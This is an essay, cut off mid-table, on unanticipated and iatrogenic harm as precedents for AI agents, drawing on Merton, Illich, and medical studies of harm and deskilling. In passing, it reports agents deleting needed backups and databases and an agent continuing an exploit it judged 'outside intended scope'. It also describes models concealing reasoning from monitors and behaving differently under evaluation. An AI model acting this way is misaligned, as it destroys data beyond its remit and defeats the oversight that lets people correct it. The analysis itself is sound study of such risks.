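# Unanticipated consequences and iatrogenic harm as precedents for AI

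## What unanticipated and iatrogenic harm are, and what kinds of evidence exist

An unanticipated consequence is a result that the person acting did not foresee. Iatrogenic harm, from the Greek words for healer and origin, is harm that comes from treatment or help itself, whether or not the helper made a mistake. In a hypothetical example of both, a doctor treats a man's pneumonia with the recommended antibiotic at the correct dose, after checking that he has no known allergies. Minutes later his throat swells, and he spends three days in intensive care with a reaction that nobody could have predicted.

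Social scientists have studied the unforeseen results of reforms since at least the 1930s, and medicine has a long record of harm from treatments that doctors trusted. Both bodies of evidence are relevant to AI because people have begun to give work to AI systems that take many steps without a person approving each one. The concern here is harm done in good faith, through ignorance, error or short-term thinking, rather than malice or AI systems that pursue goals their makers never wanted.

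### Unintended and unanticipated

Most social scientists use "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, which is a mistake. An unintended consequence is a result that the actor did not aim at, whether or not she saw it coming. The political scientist Frank de Zwart, writing in 2015, crossed the two distinctions in a table:

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | The result the actor wanted | Harm or benefit the actor foresaw and accepted |
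| **Unanticipated** | (empty) | A surprise |

One cell is empty because nobody can intend a result without having it in mind. De Zwart mainly wanted to draw attention back to the top right cell, and his plainest example is the known side effects of drugs. A doctor does not intend a drug's side effects but knows about them and weighs them against the cure. *Epidemiology of Patient Harms in New Zealand*, the protocol for a study of general practitioners' records, describes a large gray area in which doctors knowingly risk some harm to avoid a greater or more permanent one.

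De Zwart objects to the loose use of "unintended" partly for political reasons. Calling a result unintended suggests that nobody could have known, which suits whoever made the decision. By 2010 China recorded 118 boys born for every 100 girls, and scholars often call this an unintended consequence of the one-child policy. De Zwart cites research indicating that officials had foreseen it, went ahead anyway and stifled study of the subject. He calls such results permitted outcomes. Better forecasting would not have prevented them, because the decision-makers had already foreseen them.

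Whether a harm counts as anticipated also depends on whose foresight we consider and how specifically we describe the event. Doctors know that a few patients in any large group will react badly to an antibiotic, but the doctor in the invented case did not know that this patient would. Similarly, a company that releases an AI system knowing it will occasionally delete the wrong file has permitted those deletions, even though each one surprises the user who loses the file.

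Unanticipated consequences can also be good, so collecting only the bad ones makes intervention look worse than it is. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whose 1936 essay on the causes of unanticipated consequences began the modern study of them, warned against assuming that unforeseen means undesirable. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* gives a good and a bad example of what might happen at a nuclear power station. Its operators might stumble on procedures that make nuclear power safer, or the ocean water it warms might favor a new predator that destroys the existing fish. Aspirin, sold as a painkiller, turned out to help prevent heart attacks.

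### Harm, error and negligence

Writers disagree about how much "iatrogenic" covers. *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care*, an analysis of the concept across 31 papers, found 13 that treated iatrogenic harm as an unlucky result of necessary treatment and 17 that tied it to deviant or improper practice. De Kok's essay on AI in healthcare, *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, defines it as preventable injury. A reader replied with two counterexamples, bruising from blood tests and hair loss from chemotherapy, and De Kok accepted the point. The wider sense, which includes harm from proper care, is more useful because it separates what caused an injury from whether anyone was at fault.

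Patient-safety researchers use the term "adverse event" for an injury caused by medical care rather than by the disease. The term implies neither error nor negligence, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's glossary. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) reproduces two cases from the Harvard Medical Practice Study that show the difference between harm with and without negligence. In one, a patient had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The patient needed the examination, the staff performed it in the standard way, and there was no sign that the patient was at high risk. In the other, a man with rectal bleeding had a limited examination of the lower bowel, and his physician reassured him even though the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later, he had colon cancer that had spread to the liver. Reviewers counted both cases as adverse events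 but judged only the missed cancer negligent.

Negligence means care below the standard reasonably expected of an average qualified physician. Florida State University's *Patient Safety Definitions* classes a reaction to a properly given drug as unavoidable the first time, but as preventable, and perhaps negligent, if the patient was known to be allergic. If the pneumonia patient's notes had recorded an allergy, the same swollen throat would have counted as preventable, and perhaps as the result of negligence.

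What counts as "preventable" also changes as knowledge improves. AHRQ PSNet gives the example of bloodstream infections from catheters. Once researchers had published a set of steps that prevents them, reviewers may have started to judge every such infection preventable. A count of preventable harm can therefore rise while care is getting better.

An error of commission is doing something one should not have done. An error of omission is failing to do something one should have done, as with the missed cancer. Safety researchers use the term "near miss" for an error that hurts nobody, through luck or because someone catches it in time, as when a nurse brings pills to the wrong bed and the patient notices. The distinction between commission and omission matters here because helpers may not weigh the two evenly. Intervention bias is the tendency to act when doing nothing would serve as well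 or better.

### The counterfactual test

A doctor gives a man an antibiotic for pneumonia. The drug puts him in intensive care, but without it he might have died. Deciding whether the doctor harmed him requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Under the most widely accepted definition, an action harms a person if and only if they would have been better off, on balance, without it.

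Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) formalized the definition in *Counterfactual harm*. Let U₁ be how well a person fares after the action, and U₀ how well she would have fared under some default action. The harm is the expected value of max(0, U₀ − U₁), and the benefit is the expected value of max(0, U₁ − U₀). Taking the maximum stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 die either way. Under treatment 1, all 200 would have died anyway, but under treatment 2, about 100 of them would have lived without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in the average outcome always equals benefit minus harm, which is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0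 and 0.4 − 0.1). They write that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, but an algorithm that maximizes the recovery rate would rate the two equally. They propose subtracting an extra penalty for harm, with an adjustable weight, from the score the algorithm maximizes, so that it risks hurting people only for a comparatively larger benefit.

Identifying which patients a treatment killed requires knowing how the treatment works, not just outcome statistics. Equal death rates in the treated and untreated groups do not prove that the treatment hurt nobody, because it may have killed some patients and saved as many others. If the treated group has a higher death rate, the excess deaths are the minimum number the treatment killed. It may have killed more while saving others.

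How much harm an action did also depends on the default action it is compared with. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default when the question is what a medicine did, and standard clinical practice when the question is negligence. The choice matters for omissions, such as the physician's failure to detect the colon cancer. He did little harm compared with no doctor at all, since the tumor would have grown anyway, but if the default is ordinary good care, his omission may have led to the man's death.

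The default for comparison is less settled for AI. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert's prediction made alone with the one the same expert would have made using the software, and counts it as harm when the expert would have been right alone but wrong with the software. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) compares a decision an AI system is considering with a default decision, and proves that outsiders can approximately infer the system's beliefs about harm from its behavior. In practice, the alternative to an AI system might be a skilled person, a tired one, older software or nobody. An AI bookkeeper that gets 2% of invoices wrong does net harm if it replaces a clerk who got 1% wrong, but net good if the clerk got 5% wrong.

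### AI agents and good intentions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, often over many steps. *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, by the German research institute DFKI, gives web browsers as an example of such tools. The International AI Safety Report itself warns that greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

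Such a system can be called well-intentioned whether or not it feels anything. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. A system that buys apples because it believes the operator likes them counts as aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. The definition concerns motive, not knowledge or ability, so an aligned system can still miss a bad side effect of its actions.

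Christiano concedes that nobody is sure how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system. A system might try to do what its user wants but be completely wrong about what that is, and no sharp line separates such a mistake from pursuing a different goal. One rough behavioral test is whether telling the agent the relevant fact would change what it does. If it would, the error was one of knowledge; if not, the problem is probably the agent's goal. "Well-intentioned" can then mean that the agent pursues the wishes of its principal, the person or organization it acts for.

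Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw a similar boundary in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms that arise from the interaction of many parties). They define a mistake as harm that the AI system causes without knowing it. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, not knowing that the line needs maintenance. They interpret "knowing" broadly, however, and if training has taught a model to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good, they classify the resulting harm as misalignment. Some harm that a doctor would recognize as good-faith error therefore falls outside their category of mistakes.

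Shah and colleagues then set mistakes aside because they expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. They argue that it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they admit this is partly because they count only harm to humanity as a whole as severe. The argument therefore has little bearing on smaller harms, which make up most of the recorded harm from medicine. Its central premise is that AI mistakes resemble human mistakes closely enough for the same remedies to work, an empirical claim that can be checked against precedent.

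### The kinds of evidence

Theories of why purposeful action goes wrong can help identify mechanisms to look for. They are little help in estimating how often such failures happen, and a flexible theory can explain almost any failure after it happens.

Randomized trials provide the strongest evidence that a trusted practice does harm. They assign people to an intervention or a comparison group by chance, so researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the intervention. Trials can expose a misleading surrogate outcome, which is a measure used in place of the result people care about, such as heart rhythm in place of survival. They can also produce a medical reversal, the finding that an established practice is no better, or is worse, than what it replaced. Researchers have also run randomized trials of social programs. But a trial covers only the people who enrolled, the period of follow-up,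 and the outcomes researchers thought to measure.

Researchers can run controlled tests on AI systems far more cheaply, repeating one scenario many times with a single detail changed. But the scenarios are artificial, which may affect how the systems behave. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behavior accordingly.

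In a record review, clinicians read patients' charts and judge whether care caused an injury and whether anyone could have prevented it. Record reviews cover ordinary practice, which trials mostly miss. But they depend on opinion, and AHRQ PSNet reports that even highly trained reviewers usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event occurred.

Population data can reveal harm that individual patient records don't show. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real abnormality that would never have caused symptoms or death. It can't be seen in an individual patient, whose case looks like a success. The same is often true of a care cascade, the chain of further tests and treatments that one finding sets off. However, many things change in a population at once, and separating their effects requires assumptions.

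Case histories follow one decision over decades and show who knew what, and when. But they are a biased sample, because historians tend to write about disasters and not about substitutes that worked. Observations of deployed AI are recent and directly about the subject, but they cover a short period and depend heavily on what companies and users choose to disclose.

### When a precedent counts as evidence

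A story about a well-meaning doctor's error is evidence about AI only to the extent that the two cases are alike in what caused the error, what feedback could reveal it, and whether someone has the power to correct it.

How much we can learn about AI from iatrogenic harm depends partly on what caused the harm. We learn almost nothing about software from a surgeon whose hand slips because she is tired, but a doctor who relies on a wrong guideline is much closer to an AI agent that relies on wrong documentation. De Kok overstates the difference between iatrogenic harm and harm from AI. He doubts that the comparison goes far, because iatrogenic harm usually traces to a discrete act by a known party, while harm from AI emerges from data, code and institutions together. But twelve of the 31 papers in the dementia-care analysis linked iatrogenic harm to systemic issues, and *Patient Safety and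 the Question of Dignitary Harms* counts as iatrogenic a misdiagnosis that began with a clerk misfiling an X-ray, and an operation on the wrong part of the body that began with a software bug. De Kok's own main example, an algorithm that overlooked more than half of the Black patients with complex conditions, also has an identifiable central flaw, its reliance on biased data about healthcare spending.

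Medical precedents also differ in their feedback delay, the time between a harmful action and the moment someone able to stop it learns of the harm. For the antibiotic, the delay was minutes. AHRQ PSNet describes a heart-failure patient whose doctors sent him home on a diuretic with a follow-up visit in four weeks and no earlier blood test; his kidneys failed on the tenth day. Nobody could have prevented the drug's effect, but a test within the first week could have limited the damage. The faster decisions are made, the more often a mistake can be repeated before anyone learns of the harm. A doctor who makes the same bad decision twice a day makes it 60 times during a 30-day delay, while an AI agent that makes it twice a minute reaches 60 in half an hour.

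Running many copies of one AI model makes unanticipated harm worse, because the copies share nearly everything and are therefore prone to correlated errors. These are cases where the same mistake is made in many places because the decisions share one source. Doctors can make correlated errors too, since they learn from the same textbooks and guidelines. An accepted treatment that turns out to be harmful is therefore a better precedent for AI than one doctor's slip.

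Errors may well be easier to correct in AI than in medicine. A developer can update every copy of a model it hosts, whereas a medical profession has to persuade its members more or less one at a time. But an update helps only after someone has noticed the fault, and it does not restore a deleted database or revive a dead patient. A precedent can easily have the same kind of cause as an AI error but be corrected differently. It is then good evidence about how the error starts but poor evidence about how long it will last.

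## Merton's theory of why purposeful action misfires, applied to AI agents

Merton was 26 when he published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" in 1936 (Garfield, 2004, *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*). Earlier writers had discussed the subject under names such as Providence and fate. Merton named five ordinary things that stop people from foreseeing what their actions will do: ignorance, error, absorption in an immediate interest, basic values, and predictions that change what they predict.

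An invented case can be examined using each of Merton's five factors. A company's file server is 94% full, and a large data import is due that night. The administrator tells an AI agent to free 500 gigabytes. The agent finds 600 gigabytes of backups more than a year old, finds no sign that the file server still uses them, and deletes them. The import succeeds. Three weeks later the auditing system, which runs on another machine, tries to read those backups for its quarterly check. No other copy exists. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, mention a similar incident in which an agent on a routine task deleted a company's database along with all its backups.

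### Ignorance

Merton divides ignorance into several kinds. In human affairs the same act can have a range of results, so someone who knows the odds cannot know what will happen this time. If deleting year-old backups is harmless on 99 servers out of 100, an agent that knows this still does not know whether its server is the exception. Merton attributes other results to chance, because they come from so many interacting circumstances that nobody could have predicted them. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists complexity separately from ignorance. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes chance in AI as training data, the place of deployment, a user's request and some limit of the infrastructure combining in a way that no designer anticipated. The lost backups would be a case of chance if the auditors had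 switched to them only that morning because a newer set had turned out to be corrupt.

Gathering knowledge also takes time. People often have to act before they know enough, and even without a deadline, forecasting takes time away from other work. Merton remarks that an economy of social engineers is no more practicable than an economy of laundrymen. An AI agent can search a year of access logs in seconds, so it has little reason to skip that check. But if nobody ever wrote down that the auditors use the old backups, somebody has to ask them, which takes staff time that the company hoped to save by using an agent.

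The AI counterpart of ignorance is missing context. Raghavan and Schneier argue that AI systems cannot yet grasp the "vast unstated context that makes a request sensible", which is probably too sweeping, since current models fill in a good deal of unstated context correctly. But even a skilled agent can't supply a fact that appears nowhere it can look. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) suggests building agents that prefer easily reversible actions and avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear. Such an agent would move the backups to a cheaper disk for a few months. It would still have no information about the audit, but the mistake would cost a few dollars.

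Merton also warns that "we did not know enough" is close to a tautology. If adequate knowledge means enough knowledge to have foreseen the result, every surprise is due to inadequate knowledge, and the explanation is empty. Shah and colleagues come close to this tautology when they trace AI mistakes to a lack of capability or information and conclude that a major part of the remedy is to make AI systems more capable. A useful explanation would include the missing fact and the reason the agent didn't have it. A more capable agent might well think to check other machines for scheduled jobs, but greater capability helps much less if the agent could have checked all along and its training gave it no reason to.

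### Error

Error can enter at any of four points, and each would produce a different version of the storage accident.

| Where the error enters | In the storage case |
|---|---|
| Reading the present situation | The agent takes the backups for leftovers from a retired system |
| Predicting what will follow | The agent knows about the audit but expects the auditing system to use newer backups |
| Choosing a course of action | Compressing old log files would free enough space, but the agent picks deletion |
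| Carrying it out | The plan covers one folder, but a wrong path in the command removes the folder above it too |

Shah and colleagues' present-day example of a mistake belongs in the top row. An AI system took seriously a sarcastic suggestion to add glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick. The system had the text but misread it, so it lacked judgment about the text rather than more text.

Merton's main explanation for error is habit. A procedure that has worked many times becomes automatic, and people stop asking whether the conditions that made it work still hold. Training can have a similar effect on an AI agent. An agent trained on thousands of simulated servers where old backups were always safe to delete may delete them on a real server where that is unsafe. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) predicts trouble particularly when agents meet situations their designers did not anticipate.

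A clerk's habit is confined to one clerk, and a single disaster will usually cure it, but a model's habit is a correlated error that every copy may repeat until the developer updates the model. A bad habit is also hard to tell from a wrong goal. One agent may have learned that old backups are useless, and another that free space matters more than anything else, yet both behave identically on the training servers. Only the first is making an honest mistake. The second is a case of goal misgeneralization, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes as competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting.

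Merton also counts emotional distortion as a form of error, from wishful thinking to an obsessive refusal to look at part of a problem. The parallel with AI is weak here. Agents do overlook relevant facts, but emotion isn't needed to explain why. A model trained on human writing might reproduce the optimism of people who want their plans to work, even if it has no such wish itself.

### Immediate interest and basic values

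Merton's phrase "imperious immediacy of interest" refers to cases in which people care so much about the immediate result that they do not consider any other. The results they overlook can be good, as when Adam Smith's investor seeks only his own profit and enriches society. Merton finds it ironic that strong desire, which gives people every reason to study carefully how to get what they want, also biases their judgment and often prevents that study.

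For AI agents, the counterpart is reward for finishing the task. If the agent earned a point in training only when the disk fell below 80% full, other systems' needs would never have affected its score, and training would have given it no reason to look for them. Raghavan and Schneier point out that testing may not reveal the problem, because a company's benchmarks might measure whether an agent completes its tasks but not how. They add that agents increasingly fail by continuing to act, whereas traditional software usually freezes or crashes.

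The agent, unlike the people Merton described, has no self-interest. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) states that no software agent had yet set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. The agent has no stake in the disk space, so Merton's account of desire clouding judgment does not apply to it. An impatient person can sleep on a decision, but a night's delay does nothing for an agent whose training scored only completion. Its developer has to change the scoring, or its user has to spell out what else matters. The administrator, who wanted the import to run that night and mentioned nothing else, did have the kind of immediate interest Merton described.

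Basic values produce unanticipated consequences when people feel bound to act a certain way and therefore do not ask what will follow. Merton's example comes from the sociologist Max Weber. Protestant ascetics worked hard and spent little because their faith required it, and the wealth they accumulated undermined their asceticism.

In the storage case, the agent's instructions might include a privacy rule that requires it to delete customer data after twelve months. The backups contain customer records, so the agent deletes them without considering who uses them. There is no evidence that the agent feels a duty, but the rule stops it from considering the consequences, just as a duty would. Rules can also prevent harm. A rule against deleting any backup without approval would have saved the audit, and an agent with poor foresight may do better overall by following such rules blindly. An alternative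 is to build moral reasoning into the agent so that it can weigh the consequences itself, but Van de Poel (2023) argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that this may well lead to more unintended consequences and less human control.

Merton also took from Weber the idea that acting on a value can set off changes that alter the value itself. Großmann describes an AI version, "performative target shift", in which an AI system's actions influence the preferences by which people later judge it. If agents delete old backups for years and few people complain, the company may stop thinking them worth keeping, and would then no longer count the auditors' loss as a harm.

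### Predictions that change what they predict

A public prediction about people can influence how they act. Merton contrasts predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit, with Marx's prediction that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. Socialists spread Marx's prediction, workers organized partly in response, and their bargaining slowed the trend he had predicted.

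AI agents can also act on forecasts. Suppose 40 departments share a pool of storage, and each has an agent that deletes old files if the official forecast for Friday is above 90% full. The forecasters publish 98%, all 40 agents delete files, and on Friday the pool is 55% full. If the forecasters foresee this and publish 55% instead, no agent deletes anything, and the pool reaches 98%. No published forecast can be accurate here, because any figure above 90% leads to a level of 55% and any other figure leads to 98%. If the amount deleted rose smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast would be accurate.

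Agents could do worse than make a wrong forecast. If 40 departments each keep a copy of a shared backup, each department's agent might delete its copy because the other 39 have one, and no copies would be left.

Merton thought this difficulty was peculiar to human conduct, but AI agents now face it too. Of his five sources, it may be the one that applies most fully to them, because it requires neither emotion nor self-interest. Copies of one model may be worse than people, because they may all react to a forecast in the same way. Out of 40 human administrators, some would delete files at once, some would put it off, and a few would never read the forecast. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, makes the related point that copying a system many times can greatly expand what it can affect.

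*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes an AI system that only makes predictions and accounts for the effects of publishing them. Such a system might find that no public forecast for the storage pool can be right, but it could not fix the problem. The company would have to change how the agents respond, for instance by giving each a quota.

### Several causes at once

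Merton warns that no single factor explains a case. With small changes, the storage accident would fit any of his five headings, and in a real company several would probably apply at once. The list is therefore more useful as a checklist before an accident than as an explanation afterwards, when someone can always find a heading that fits.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes four sources of AI accidents from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues: inappropriate objectives, inadequate supervision, unsafe exploration, and difficulties under changed conditions. In Merton's account, changed conditions turn a habit into an error. Inappropriate objectives have no obvious place on his list, because his actors choose their own purposes. An AI agent works toward a purpose that somebody else wrote down, so either the person or the agent can fail to foresee the result. The administrator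 may know about the audit but not think to mention it, or may mention it to an agent that then misjudges what the audit requires. Merton's questions therefore have to be asked about both the person who delegates and the agent.

### What logs and stated reasoning can settle

Merton saw attribution as one of two problems of method in studying unanticipated consequences. Attributing a consequence to an action requires knowing what would have happened without the action. He asks, for example, how far anyone can attribute the spread of organized crime to Prohibition.

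Tracing consequences to an action is partly easier with AI agents. The server's log records that the agent's account ran a deletion command at 9:14 p.m., and on which files. But the log does not show that the audit would otherwise have succeeded. The backups might already have been unreadable, or the disk might have filled up that night and stopped the auditing system anyway. Engineers with a saved copy of the server could rerun the evening without the deletion, which nobody can do with Prohibition. The rerun would still leave out the auditors and whatever they would have done when the system failed.

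The other problem is establishing what the purpose was. Merton mentions the rider who was thrown from his horse and declared that he was simply dismounting, passing off an accident as intended. Großmann worries about the reverse, that intentions are so easy to reconstruct afterwards that people can describe almost any harmful result as unintended. The administrator may now sincerely remember having meant temporary files. Großmann proposes judging an AI system against intentions fixed in advance, which he compares with negligence law. By that standard, if an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, later harm from transformers would not show that the system had been misaligned.

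Merton thought that the purposes of organized groups were easier to establish than those of individuals, because organizations usually have to state their goals, truthfully or not. An AI agent's purpose is even easier to establish in one respect, because the company normally has the exact instruction on file. But it is much harder to find out what the agent's training added to that instruction.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and reasoning that mentions the harm is strong evidence that the agent anticipated it. If the agent wrote that another system might need the backups but that the task required the space, it anticipated the loss, which therefore belongs with what de Zwart calls permitted outcomes. Großmann quotes a passage from the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope"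 and that it should continue.

Reasoning that does not mention the harm is much weaker evidence of what the agent foresaw, because a model can use information without writing it down. Großmann also cites research in which training against a monitor that reads such reasoning encouraged models to conceal things, and other research in which monitoring became less reliable once agents knew about it. An explanation given after the accident is even weaker evidence, because by then the agent may have been told the outcome, which the thrown rider in Merton's example also knew.

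Merton's test was whether the supposed purpose makes sense together with the action, the situation and what we know of the actor. With an AI agent, engineers can also check directly whether knowing the relevant fact would have changed what it did. They can restart the agent a hundred times from the same point and, in half of the runs, include a note that the auditors use the old backups. If it deletes the backups in most runs without the note and hardly ever with it, then lacking that fact led it to delete them, whatever its reasoning contained.

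### Later work that applies Merton to AI

Little has been written applying Merton's theory to AI agents, and no scholarly work appears to apply all five of his sources of unanticipated consequences to them. Orange Pill Wiki's *Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Action* applies all five to society's adoption of AI rather than to AI agents. It is also weak evidence, because the same site hosts *Robert K. Merton*, a book in which the AI model Opus 4.6 simulates Merton's way of thinking.

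Researchers may be using Merton's ideas without his name. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", which *A Mertonian Toolkit*, by Muller, explains as a field absorbing an idea so fully that people forget its source. Garfield's figures fit the explanation. By 2004 he had found more than 240 papers that cited the 1936 essay, in indexes whose social science coverage began only in 1956, while a database search for the phrase itself found some 60,000.

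Sociologists have begun to study AI agents with concepts other than Merton's. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) starts from experiments in which groups of agents developed shared conventions and collective biases, and warns against treating the agents as human. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) draws on the sociology of disasters to interpret that year's agent incidents.

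The most careful use of Merton concerns the people who build such systems. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists from ten North American research universities about the unintended consequences of their work. Half were professors and half were doctoral students or postdocs. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas, and all 20 had built systems as part of their research.

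All 20 said researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work produce some. None looked for them proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none. They usually thought about them when a grant application or conference required a statement, or after something had gone wrong. One researcher released a demonstration system without expecting many people to try it, and the public sent it more than a million adversarial inputs.

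Do and colleagues connect these results to two of Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences. The first is ignorance, since many of the researchers did not know how to anticipate consequences. The second is a focus on immediate results, which the pressure to publish quickly reinforced. Some researchers relied on their universities' ethics boards to catch problems, although the federal rule that governs those boards excludes effects on society from their review.

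The sample was small and confined to universities, and Do and colleagues warn that participants may have exaggerated their concern, which would make the lack of action more striking. The study also predates today's AI agents, so it is evidence about how researchers thought in the early 2020s. Several participants believed that good intentions made harm less likely, and one said that "researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful."

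## Illich's three levels of medical harm, applied to helpful AI

Merton's theory concerns actions that go wrong, but the social critic Ivan Illich argued in the 1970s that a helping institution can do harm even when most of its individual actions go right. He opens his book *Medical Nemesis* by calling the medical establishment "a major threat to health". *Medical Nemesis 40 years on* reconsiders that line in light of later events. Illich did not accuse doctors of bad faith, and he thought it inaccurate to blame the rising cost of medicine on their greed.

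Illich distinguished three levels of iatrogenic harm. Clinical harm is damage to a patient from treatment. Social harm comes from the way a society organizes care, for instance when it makes people more dependent on professionals or takes away their right to look after themselves. Cultural harm is the destruction of traditional ways of making sense of pain, sickness and death, as TheCollector's *Ivan Illich’s Medical Nemesis* explains. A man with chronic back pain might suffer all three. His painkillers give him a stomach ulcer, his employer lets him rest only with a doctor's note, and when the doctors can do no more, nobody in his family knows how to live with pain that has no cure.

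### The point at which help defeats its purpose

Illich claimed that once medicine passes a critical intensity, injuries to patients stop being errors or accidents and become part of how medicine works. He thought only a decline of the whole enterprise could then reduce them.

Social harm has a similar turning point, which Illich called a radical monopoly. It stops people from doing something themselves, whereas an ordinary monopoly only stops them from buying it elsewhere. When planners build a city around cars, people who would rather walk find everything too far away. Medicine becomes a radical monopoly when caring for one another at home becomes an offense. NYU's *Limits to Medicine* concludes that medicine set out to give people a better and more equal chance to cope on their own but ended up destroying that chance.

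The claim that medicine defeats its own purpose could mean that extra medicine does less and less good, that it makes people sicker, or that people would be healthier with no medicine at all. Illich's figures support at most the first reading. American health spending rose from 4.5% of national product in 1962 to 8.4% in 1975, yet he wrote that the life expectancy of adult men had begun to fall and would probably fall further. Of every 100 men who turned 45, 90 lived to 55 in the United States and 95 in Sweden. But Sweden had modern medicine too, and smoking, diet and traffic also kill men in middle age. His forecast was also wrong, since American men now live several years longer than they did in 1975.

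Medicine can't take credit for all of that gain, but Illich gave it very little credit for anything. Illich (1976) headed one section of the first American edition "Doctors' Effectiveness—an Illusion". Counting the injuries medicine causes can't show that it does net harm without also counting the illnesses it cures.

The same objection applies to AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way. With AI, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and their workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group, though the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Anyone who claims AI help has passed Illich's threshold has to weigh such gains against the losses.

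### Bad advice and bad actions

AI has a counterpart to clinical harm in Illich's sense only if it leaves people worse off overall than they would have been without it, so occasional errors are not enough.

Some users are clearly worse off when the AI system is wrong. Sánchez reports studies in which the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply after an incorrect AI suggestion, and in which bad advice from a model misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Whether AI does net harm depends on how often it misleads doctors and how often it corrects mistakes they would have made. In the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors apparently ignored much of its correct advice.

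To show that AI had passed the threshold, one would also have to show that harm rises with use and that using more AI to fix the harm adds to it. For example, a company might assign a second agent to check the work of the first, and then a third because the second keeps reversing correct work. If total errors rise with each added agent, Illich's description fits, but if they fall, the company has an ordinary engineering problem.

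### Colonoscopists before and after AI

Illich's idea of social harm predicts that people who rely on AI become less able to do without it. To establish this, researchers have to measure how well people perform without AI, before and after they start using it, and rule out other reasons for a change.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, with doctors who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centers installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those done without AI in roughly the three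 months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Lost skill may not explain the whole drop. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program, and the centers used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried with so many more patients, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger and more often male, but adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. The average number of advanced adenomas, the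 more serious findings, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

Another of the Polish figures adds to the doubt. With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before AI arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. If AI helps and only unaided skill had declined, the rate with AI should have been higher than the rate before it arrived. One explanation is that something about the patients or the workload made adenomas harder to find, whatever the doctors' skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another, that relying on AI lowers the unaided rate, so trials comparing aided and unaided rates overstate what AI adds. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from their data.

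Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, examined whether any loss of skill lasts. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and the researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
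|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

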